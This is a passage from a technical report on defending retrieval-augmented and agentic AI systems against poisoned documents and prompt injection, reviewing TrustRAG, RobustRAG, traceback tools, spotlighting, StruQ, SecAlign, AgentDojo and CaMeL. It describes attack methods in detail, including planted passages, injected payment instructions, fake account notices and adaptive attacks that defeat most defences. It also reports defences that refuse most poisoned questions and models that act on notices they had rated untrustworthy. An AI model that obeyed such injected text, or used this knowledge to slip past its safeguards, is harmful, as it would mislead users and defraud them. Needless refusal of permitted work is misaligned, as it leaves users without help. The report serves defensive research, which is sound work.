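Retrieving more texts can dilute planted ones without identifying them. The defence relies on the extra texts being genuine and useful. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test with five planted passages, the system gave answers containing the target on 96 of 100 questions when it retrieved five texts, and on 78 when it retrieved ten. With one planted passage, the count fell only from 60 to 59. An attacker can also respond by planting more texts, and CorruptRAG, which claims that the other texts are outdated, loses little effectiveness as their number grows.

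Rewording the question relies on the planted text matching only the original wording. It adds little overhead, but an attacker can train on reworded questions, as Confundo does. Because the false document is still about the right subject, a search good enough to find genuine documents for a reworded question will often find it too.

### Comparing documents with the model's memory

TrustRAG's second stage deals with planted texts that get through the first. The model writes down its internal knowledge about the question without using the retrieved texts. It then compares this with the texts, groups the information that agrees, and discards what seems irrelevant, malicious or in conflict. Finally, it answers from either its internal knowledge or the remaining documents, whichever it rates as more reliable.

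This stage accounts for nearly all of TrustRAG's success against a single planted text. With both stages, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 39% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 48% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 24% to 8% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy on clean questions rose by 2 to 8 percentage points. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the extra steps roughly doubled the time per question.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the style and reasoning of the planted texts to make them harder to group. Even then, the attack succeeded at most 9% of the time on Natural Questions with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model.

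However, these datasets favour a defence that uses the model's memory. GPT-4o answered 64–80% of the questions correctly with no documents, so its memory was usually a good guide to which document was false. The tests don't include cases where a true document, such as the report of John Ternus's appointment at Apple, corrects an outdated memory. The defence is therefore least suitable for recent events.

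An attacker can also prepare for the comparison. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG explain away the accepted answer, so they target the conflict that TrustRAG asks the model to resolve. PoisonedRAG's low success rates against TrustRAG may therefore not carry over to these attacks.

### Giving each passage one vote

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. An ordinary system puts all the passages into one context, where a single persuasive passage can influence how the model reads the others.

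A simple vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose that seven of ten passages support the true answer and that the model replies "I don't know" to the other three. The vote is 7 to 0. If an attacker replaces three of the true passages with false ones, it becomes 4 to 3 and the true answer still wins. Replacing four makes it 3 to 4, and the false answer wins. More generally, if the true answer starts with T votes and the leading false answer with F, the true answer survives m replacements when

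T − m > F + m, or m < (T − F) / 2

The guarantee holds however the false passages are worded. A passage with a long list of invented endorsements still gets only one vote, and it can't change the answer the model gives from any other passage. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, unlike a success rate measured against a known attack.

Replacing true passages is the worst case. An attacker who can only *add* passages pushes out the lowest-ranked of the ten, which may be the three that supported nothing. Four planted passages would then remove those three and one true passage, leaving the true answer ahead by 6 to 4. To certify a result against m added passages, Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the 10 − m genuine passages that must remain. The true answer is safe if its lead among them exceeds m. With five planted passages, only five genuine ones remain,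 so the lead can't exceed five and no guarantee is possible.

### How RobustRAG combines written answers

Counting votes works for multiple-choice questions, but the same written answer can be worded in different ways. For example, "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as one answer. RobustRAG has two ways to handle this.

The *keyword* method takes the words and phrases from each separate answer, ignoring replies of "I don't know", and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't add to its count. A keyword survives if its count is at least

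min(0.2 × n, 3)

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then answers the original question from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. If eight of ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 1.6, so a name has to appear in at least two answers. A false name from one planted passage would not survive.

To certify the result for a question, the software works out which keywords will always survive, which never can, and which an attacker could push over the threshold. It then asks the model to answer with every combination of the uncertain keywords, and certifies the question only if all the answers are correct. This requires knowing the true answer, so certification is used to evaluate the system in advance, not when a user asks a question.

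The *decoding* method combines the answers one token at a time. For each passage, the model computes a probability for every next token, and the software adds these probabilities across the passages. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so if the leading token has 5.2 and the runner-up 1.1, one added passage can't reverse their order. For longer texts, when the lead is too small, the software uses the token that the model would choose without any documents.

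Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 questions from each dataset, with ten Google search results per question and at most one planted passage. RealtimeQA consists of questions about the news.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Keyword method, clean → certified | Decoding method, clean → certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 69% | 71% → 38% | 62% → 37% |
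| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% → 34% | 61% → 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% → 31% | 53% → 36% |

A certified accuracy of 38% means that the system will answer 38% of questions correctly whatever a single added passage contains. An attack won't necessarily succeed on the other 62%. In the researchers' tests with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 80% to 15% with the keyword method and 11% with the decoding method. For multiple-choice questions, where a plain vote works, certified accuracy was 69–71%.

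In most of these tests, the defences lowered accuracy on clean questions only slightly, but the questions usually needed only one passage. Zhou and colleagues tested the keyword method on HotpotQA, where many questions require combining facts from different passages. For example, if one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone shows where the film's director was born. Accuracy was 54% with each of three models, compared with 71–82% without a defence.

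Putting several passages in each group gives the model more evidence at once. With groups of three, the decoding method's 7-point loss on RealtimeQA disappeared. But ten passages then make only four groups, and one planted passage can spoil a whole group, so the guarantee weakens.

Measurements of the extra running time differ widely. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the usual time, because the separate calls to the model are short and many can run at once. Zhou and colleagues measured 11 to 12 times, which suggests they ran the calls one after another.

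### When false passages fill the context

Voting can't help if every retrieved passage is false, because ten planted pages saying that Cook runs OpenAI produce the same 10–0 vote as ten genuine pages saying that Ternus runs Apple. To tell these cases apart, the system needs information from outside the passages, such as the model's memory or a reliable record of who published them.

Voting can fail well before poisoned texts fill the context. For most questions in the *Practical Poisoning Attacks* test, fewer than three of the five retrieved texts supported the correct answer. If only two do, replacing one of them with a poisoned text produces a tie. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate against RobustRAG rose from 27% at the lowest poisoning rate to 83% at the highest.

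Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of false passages realistic for web search, since an attacker would struggle to take over all the top results. That is reasonable for a popular subject but not for a data void. A network such as Pravda also publishes the same story on many domains, and a simple vote would count each copy as a separate source. Giving each independent source one vote would help, but the software would first have to work out which sites belong to the same network.

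### Tracing the source of a wrong answer

A defence can also start after a user reports a wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed one such defence, RAGForensics, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It retrieves the top k texts for the user's question and asks a language model whether each one leads to the reported answer. It sets aside those that do and retrieves again, until it has k texts that the model classifies as harmless. If the suspicious texts are then removed from the collection, the next person to ask the question will get only texts that passed the check.

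A planted text may lead to the false answer without stating it plainly. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Taught the Lie?* that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the text and the answer. Their system, RAGOrigin, measures a text's influence by experiment.

RAGOrigin ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into blocks of k texts. It runs the question with one block at a time and checks whether the wrong answer appears. If k is 5 and an attacker has planted 12 closely matching texts, the first three blocks will probably reproduce the wrong answer and later ones will not. The search stops once enough blocks have produced a different answer, so it does not have to test millions of unrelated texts.

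It then scores each text in those blocks on three equally weighted measures: its similarity to the question in the retriever's embeddings, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it contributes to the wrong answer. The first two correspond to the retrieval condition and the third to the generation condition. A clustering method separates high scores from low ones without a fixed threshold. The researchers tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks, including three designed to evade it, and report high accuracy throughout.

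Both systems depend on someone recognising the error. Users who don't know the answer are the most likely to be misled, so the most harmful falsehoods may produce few reports. RAGOrigin's design also assumes the reports are honest. An attacker could report a true answer as false, and a system that looks for the texts behind a reported answer would then trace it to genuine documents. Someone therefore has to check the facts before deleting anything.

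A wrong answer may come from an error the model learned in training rather than from a planted text. RAGForensics tries to detect such cases and supply better documents instead of treating the existing ones as the cause. Correctly identifying a planted text doesn't help the first user it misled, but it can lead the operator to the account or website that supplied it, and to other falsehoods from the same source.

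### Checking what a defence prevents and causes

Most studies judge a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate. Dahal and Xiong argue that this can hide both failures and successes. They keep the question, target answer and model fixed and record four answers:

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrieval | The system's normal answer | What the defence changes when there is no attack |
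| Poisoned retrieval | What the attack achieves | What the attack achieves against the defence |

Comparing the two poisoned answers question by question shows how often the defence prevents a target answer and how often it *introduces* one that wasn't there before:

net reduction = prevented − introduced

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers but introduced 20 others. The total was 60 out of 100 with or without it, so the defence seemed to achieve nothing.

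But this count treated any answer containing the target as a successful attack. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented cases, but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the system mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer *endorsed* the target. The table gives both counts out of 100 for each defence, again with Llama-3-8B and five retrieved texts. The keyword method is adapted from RobustRAG, and the caution prompt is an added instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence.

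| Dataset and planted passages | Scoring | No defence | Keyword method | Caution prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | Contains target | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, 1 | Endorses target | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | Contains target | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | Endorses target | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | Contains target | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
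| Natural Questions, 1 | Endorses target | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | Contains target | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | Endorses target | 59 | 47 | 65 | 2 |

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two defences. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, the keyword method scores slightly better than TrustRAG if a mention counts, but much worse if only an endorsement counts.

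In a check of 100 answers, people agreed with the judge on 64 of the 69 for which it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain about another 26. The main result for TrustRAG holds despite this uncertainty. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the judge was uncertain about 10 of TrustRAG's answers, and counting all 10 as endorsements of the target would raise the total to 21, well below the 35 without a defence.

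The caution prompt made the attack more successful, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The reason is unclear, but a model told to avoid unreliable evidence still has to identify which passage is unreliable, and it may rate a planted text that answers the question directly as more reliable than genuine ones that only touch on it. Forewarnings did reduce harmful actions by most of the agents in *Beyond Belief*, so an operator can't assume a warning that helps with one task will help with another.

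The keyword method may have done poorly on HotpotQA because it had only five retrieved passages to work with. If the adapted version kept RobustRAG's default settings, five passages could never raise the threshold above 1, so a false name that appeared in a single answer would be kept. The defence was designed for ten passages, and these results don't measure how well it would do with that many.

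The comparison also depends on how many answers contain the target without an attack. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG raised that number from 17 to 29, perhaps because its answers are long and discuss alternatives. The number under attack was 60 with or without TrustRAG. An evaluation that measured only the increase caused by poisoning would therefore show a fall from 43 (60 − 17) to 31 (60 − 29), an apparent 12-point improvement due entirely to the higher count for clean questions.

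Small errors in test software can change the measured results more than the defences do. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of the keyword method's final answers. On HotpotQA, the target appeared in 23 of these shortened answers with one planted passage and 26 with five, compared with 60 and 91 of the full answers. The researchers recovered the full answers without rerunning the tests because they had kept the raw output, which is a good reason to publish the answers along with the rates.

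### Refusals and unequal harm

A system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. Refusing can be the right response to conflicting evidence, but a low rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a defence has found the false document or stopped the system from being useful.

Besides the provenance filter, the building-regulations thesis tested a check on the graph and a final check on whether the cited text supported the answer. Six of the seven combinations of these defences met the target for attack success. But every combination that included the final check did so by refusing 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 points. In the main experiment, the final check never found that a cited text contradicted an answer. The system withheld answers because the check could not confirm them.

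It is also unclear how many useful answers TrustRAG loses in achieving its low endorsement rates. Dahal and Xiong's judge couldn't decide whether 147 of its answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions were correct, and the number was 139 on Natural Questions. When five planted passages filled the HotpotQA context, TrustRAG endorsed the target only 9 times, but no genuine passage was left, so its answers must have come from the model's memory or avoided the question. Evaluations need to report correct answers, target answers, other wrong answers and refusals separately.

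The attack success rate can also miss harm. In another of the thesis's experiments, the attacker planted notices of amendments that didn't exist. The system repeated the invented notice in all 18 answers, and the scoring often marked those answers as correct because they contained the right value. A builder who read such an answer might still follow the false amendment.

Published rates are hard to compare because each study chooses its own attacks. Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, with RobustRAG a notable exception. They also found that only 2 of the 56 defence papers dealt with attacks on unknown future questions or whole bodies of information, and both were about protecting private data. A defence tested on 100 known target questions may do much worse against someone trying to influence the answers to every question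 about a company.

Two systems with the same error rate can also cause different amounts of harm. If each gives the target answer on 5 of 100 questions, one may be wrong about film casts and the other about drug doses. In building regulations, a false value that makes an escape stair too narrow is more dangerous than one that makes it too wide. He's benchmark therefore labelled each question with the seriousness of an error and recorded whether the false value loosened or tightened the rule. Weighting errors by seriousness barely changed the error rate, and the attack worked about equally well in both directions, so the unweighted rate was not misleading in this case.

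Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3, so the system's tone gave readers little help in spotting the errors. An average over questions chosen by a researcher also doesn't predict what an attacker will achieve, because attackers can try many questions and keep the few where the defence fails and the wrong answer is most useful to them.

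## Defences that stop injected text from taking control

Comparing documents does little to stop planted text that contains an instruction. If a delivery update contains a fraudster's hidden instruction to pay £2,400, the other emails in the inbox won't include anything that confirms or contradicts it. The operator has to prevent text written by outsiders from controlling what the agent does.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to an old weakness of payphones. A 2600 Hz tone signalled to the exchange that a caller had hung up, and it travelled on the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone who could play that tone, for example with a toy whistle from a cereal box, could make free calls. Phone companies fixed this by separating the signals from the voices. Programmers later solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and users' text separately.

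A language model receives the user's request and an email as one sequence of tokens, and the markers between them are tokens too. Ordinary instruction tuning teaches the model to follow instructions in its input, which leads it to follow them wherever they appear.

### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defences to implement change how a document looks without changing the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to mark the text. In each, the system prompt also explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly when summarising documents.

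| Version of spotlighting | What happens to the document | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | About 50–60% |
| Delimiting | Special symbols mark its beginning and end | About half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | A special character replaces every space | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Software converts it into a code such as base64 | 0.0% |

The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. A warning in the system prompt, without marking the document text, made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Delimiting, which puts symbols around the document, is easy to defeat because an attacker who knows the symbols can add them to the planted text and make the document seem to end early.

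Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them a lot, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The lowest attack rates for encoding come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of the protection may exist only because the model couldn't read the documents properly.

Spotlighting may also work for a different reason than intended. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email. According to the paper, it worked mainly by breaking the injected words into different tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. The markers may therefore have given the model little information about who wrote the text, and the defence would probably do badly against attacks in some languages.

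### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

A developer can instead train the model to give instructions from some sources priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should agree if a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the user asks it to sell a car for a dollar.

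The OpenAI researchers created training examples of both kinds. For instructions that fit, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had not seen the conflicting instructions. A second model, trained to confuse the first, wrote injections for web search results.

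This made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust on attacks like those in training, and up to 34% more robust on kinds left out of training, including injections in the results of tools other than web browsing. General ability stayed about the same, but the model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. It also learned to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result, which is a problem when the user wants the agent to follow a set-up guide. OpenAI later used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and treats violations near the top of the hierarchy as more serious.

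StruQ has only two levels, prompt and data. Its software separates them with reserved tokens and deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The researchers then train the model on ordinary examples, each with an instruction, the right response and sometimes data. They leave half the examples unchanged, along with any others that contain no data. In the rest, they add an unrelated instruction to the data but keep the original response as the correct one.

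This training cut the success rate of hand-written attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B from as much as 96% to at most 2%, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. But attacks that use a computer search to find effective wording, like the optimised prompts described earlier, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, put this weakness down to what the training rewards. StruQ minimises

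−log p(correct response | input)

which says nothing about the response the attacker wants. SecAlign uses the same kind of examples but trains on both responses:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log p(correct) − change in log p(injected)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), β is 0.1, and the changes are relative to the model before this training. In an invented example, training raises the log-probability of a long correct response from −50 to −40 but leaves the short injected response at −10. StruQ's loss falls from 50 to 40, although the injected response is still far more probable. SecAlign's loss is 0.31. If training also lowers the injected response to −60, StruQ's loss remains 40, while SecAlign's falls to 0.002. SecAlign therefore keeps training the model to make the injected response less probable.

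The strongest computer-optimised attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct without a defence, 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 97%, 45% and 8%. SecAlign did not lower the quality of ordinary answers, and its training changed less than 0.5% of the weights, though it needed nearly twice the usual memory. These are good results for small models, but the test attacks were only meant to make a reply begin with a certain word. An attacker who wants an agent to send an email has to achieve more, but can also exploit a longer and more complicated task.

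### Screening text and restricting tools

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests defences on 97 user tasks in simulated email, messaging, travel and banking accounts, such as paying a bill that the agent first has to open. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. After each test, software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether, for example, money went to the attacker.

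More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weak models couldn't carry out the attacker's task either. The table shows the effect of three defences on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48–58%, depending on the run | 50% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 28% | 67% |
| Injection detector | 8% | 21% |
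| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56% |

The detector is a small classifier that screens each tool result and stops the agent if it finds an injection. The completion rate is low partly because the detector stops the agent during real attacks. But Debenedetti and colleagues also found that it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed significantly fewer tasks when there was no attack.

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can often stop an agent that reads a lot of text. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails, independently of one another, and the agent stops at the first alarm. A task that requires reading 20 emails would then fail 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰) even without an attacker.

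Detectors also lack context. Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to an account is harmless if it comes from the user but may be an attack if it comes from a document. A guard that sees the user's request and the proposed tool call has more context. *StepGuard* (2026) describes tests of a guard model that runs just before each tool does. One of the benchmarks is AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guard that blocked all of them would fail some tasks.

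With the tool filter, the agent chooses the tools it needs before reading anything untrusted, and loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, can still read them but can't send any. This defence doesn't depend on judging whether the text is malicious. It fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

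### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of the low rates above come from attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The attackers could change their approach after each failure, and they included automated searches and more than 500 people in an online competition. The table shows the automated results for some of the injection defences.

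| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's request | Marking | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detection | 71% |

Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign had reported a figure of 2%, but the people in the competition succeeded in every scenario they tried. The automated search succeeded only 69% of the time on a selected group of those scenarios, so a defence that withstands an automated search may still fail against people.

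These rates don't show how often ordinary attackers succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and some of the searches could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who sends one email gets much less feedback. But most of the detectors are public, so a patient attacker could download one and practise against it. The researchers say the rates aren't comparable between defences because the tests differed. They also say detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

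The number of attempts matters even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A published injection success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attackers up to 10 rounds against each defended agent. It also cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight indirect injection defences tested, and notes that few such tests cover agents that browse the web.

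Recent models also resist fixed attacks better than adapted ones. In Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 nearly always resisted a simple fake review but rarely resisted wording found by an automated search. A developer who tested only the simple review would have concluded that the models were nearly immune.

### CaMeL, step by step

Some designs assume that the model will sometimes obey an injection, so they limit what can happen next. Edoardo Debenedetti and others proposed one such design, CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

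Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's £2,400 invoice, using the account details in the supplier's latest email. The first model, called the privileged model, sees only this request, which the system trusts. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
email   = read_latest_email("supplier")
account = extract("account number", email)
pay(account, 2400)
```

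The interpreter then runs the plan. On the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no access to tools. An injected instruction in the email may take over this model completely, but the model can only return a value for `account`. The privileged model never receives that value, so nothing in the email can make it add another payment to the plan.

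The interpreter also gives each value a tag, called a *capability*, that records where the value came from. Here, the amount came from the user and the account number came from an email. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a *security policy* checks the tags. If the operator's policy allows payments only when both the amount and the account number come from trusted sources, the interpreter will block this payment, even though it is part of the plan.

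The protection depends on what the policy checks. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted tag. But the policy for sending email requires only a trusted subject and body, so the message goes out. The policy guarantees that outsiders can't alter the message, but it lets them choose who receives it.

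*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. This result isn't directly comparable with the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, which covered 12 defences but not CaMeL. Five of those researchers had helped design CaMeL. It does have a better reason to hold up than the defences they tested, since rewording an injection can't add a tool call to a plan that already exists.

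CaMeL's main drawback is that it can't do some useful tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data, such as carrying out whatever a colleague's email requests. The privileged model can't plan those steps without reading the email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds that CaMeL relies on a trustworthy request and correct policies. Information can also leak through side channels, as when an outsider can infer a private fact from whether the agent takes a certain step, and actions that are each allowed can cause harm in combination.

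Injected text can also reach a planner through tool descriptions, because the planner needs to know which tools exist. *SPA* (2026) describes ACE, a system that first uses only the user's request to make a plan with imaginary tools, then matches those tools to real ones. This would keep poisoned descriptions like those in MCPTox away from the planner. However, the agent can't continue if no real tool matches or if the request is too vague to define a tool.

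### Simpler designs and human confirmation

Many applications don't need an agent that can do almost anything. For these, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They give six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

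| Design | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | What the user sees in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted text | The values in those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a limited result, such as yes or no | The result for that document |
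| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The values passed from the second model to the tools |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a full program before reading untrusted text, as in CaMeL | The values that the program extracts |
| Context minimisation | The agent turns the user's message into a query, then removes the message before answering | The information that the query returns |

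The map-reduce design resembles RobustRAG, which also reads each passage separately. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. An injected instruction in one file can't make the agent send other files to the attacker. It can at most get its own file marked as an invoice, which an attacker could also do without injection by writing a fake invoice.

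An agent can also ask the user to confirm before it acts. This works well if the agent asks rarely and shows the user the information needed to decide. A person who has to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may start approving them without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will let unsafe actions through.

A system that tracks where values come from could ask the user for approval less often and give more useful details when it does. It could pay a saved account without asking and stop only when an account number comes from an email. If the request only asks whether to pay the supplier £2,400, the user will probably approve it. The user is more likely to investigate if the request also shows that the account number arrived in an email this morning and differs from the one used for the last 12 payments.

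### The two payment attacks again

The fraudster from earlier in the report has two ways to get the company's £2,400. The table applies each defence to both.

| Defence | Injected instruction, when the user asked for a summary of emails | False notice of a new account, when the user asked to pay the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, instruction hierarchy, StruQ or SecAlign | Makes the model less likely to obey | Does little, because the notice needn't contain an instruction |
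| Injection detector | Stops the agent if it recognises the injection | Probably finds nothing to detect |
| Tool filter or fixed plan | Prevents the payment, because a summary doesn't require one | Allows the payment, because the user asked for it |
| CaMeL, with payments only to saved accounts | Prevents the payment | Blocks the payment, but would also block a genuine change of account |
| Human confirmation | Works if the user notices an unexpected payment | Works if the user checks the account number elsewhere |

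The results in the first column depend on the user's request. If the user had asked the agent to pay an invoice, the agent would have needed the payment tool, and an injection could have tried to change the account number. A tool filter would not prevent that, but CaMeL's policy would, because the number would still be tagged as coming from the email.

Training against injections may even teach a model to rely on false notices. In StruQ's unchanged training examples that include data, the correct response uses the data as given. If a fraudster's email gives a new account number and the instruction is to find that number, the correct response is the fraudster's number. In *Beyond Belief*, models acted on many notices they had just rated untrustworthy, even though there were no injected instructions to obey.

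The defences that work against the false notice limit what the agent can do with it. The operator could cap payments to a new account at £100 until someone has verified the account, which would reduce the loss from £2,400 to £100. Earlier payments would also have to count towards the cap, or the fraudster could collect the full amount through a series of notices. The cap works whether or not the model treats the notice as true, but it delays payments to suppliers who really have changed banks.

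None of this helps a user who only wants to know the supplier's account number. CaMeL would plan to read the email, extract the number and display it. The quarantined model would extract the number correctly, the policy would have no payment to block, and the user would get the fraudster's number. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains an injection that makes the model choose it. Isolating the model that reads the listing doesn't help, because the attacker only wants to change the recommendation.

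A tag can warn the user that the number came from an unverified email, but it can't supply the correct number. If the company has no record of the change, someone could call the supplier at a phone number from an old invoice instead of the one in the email.
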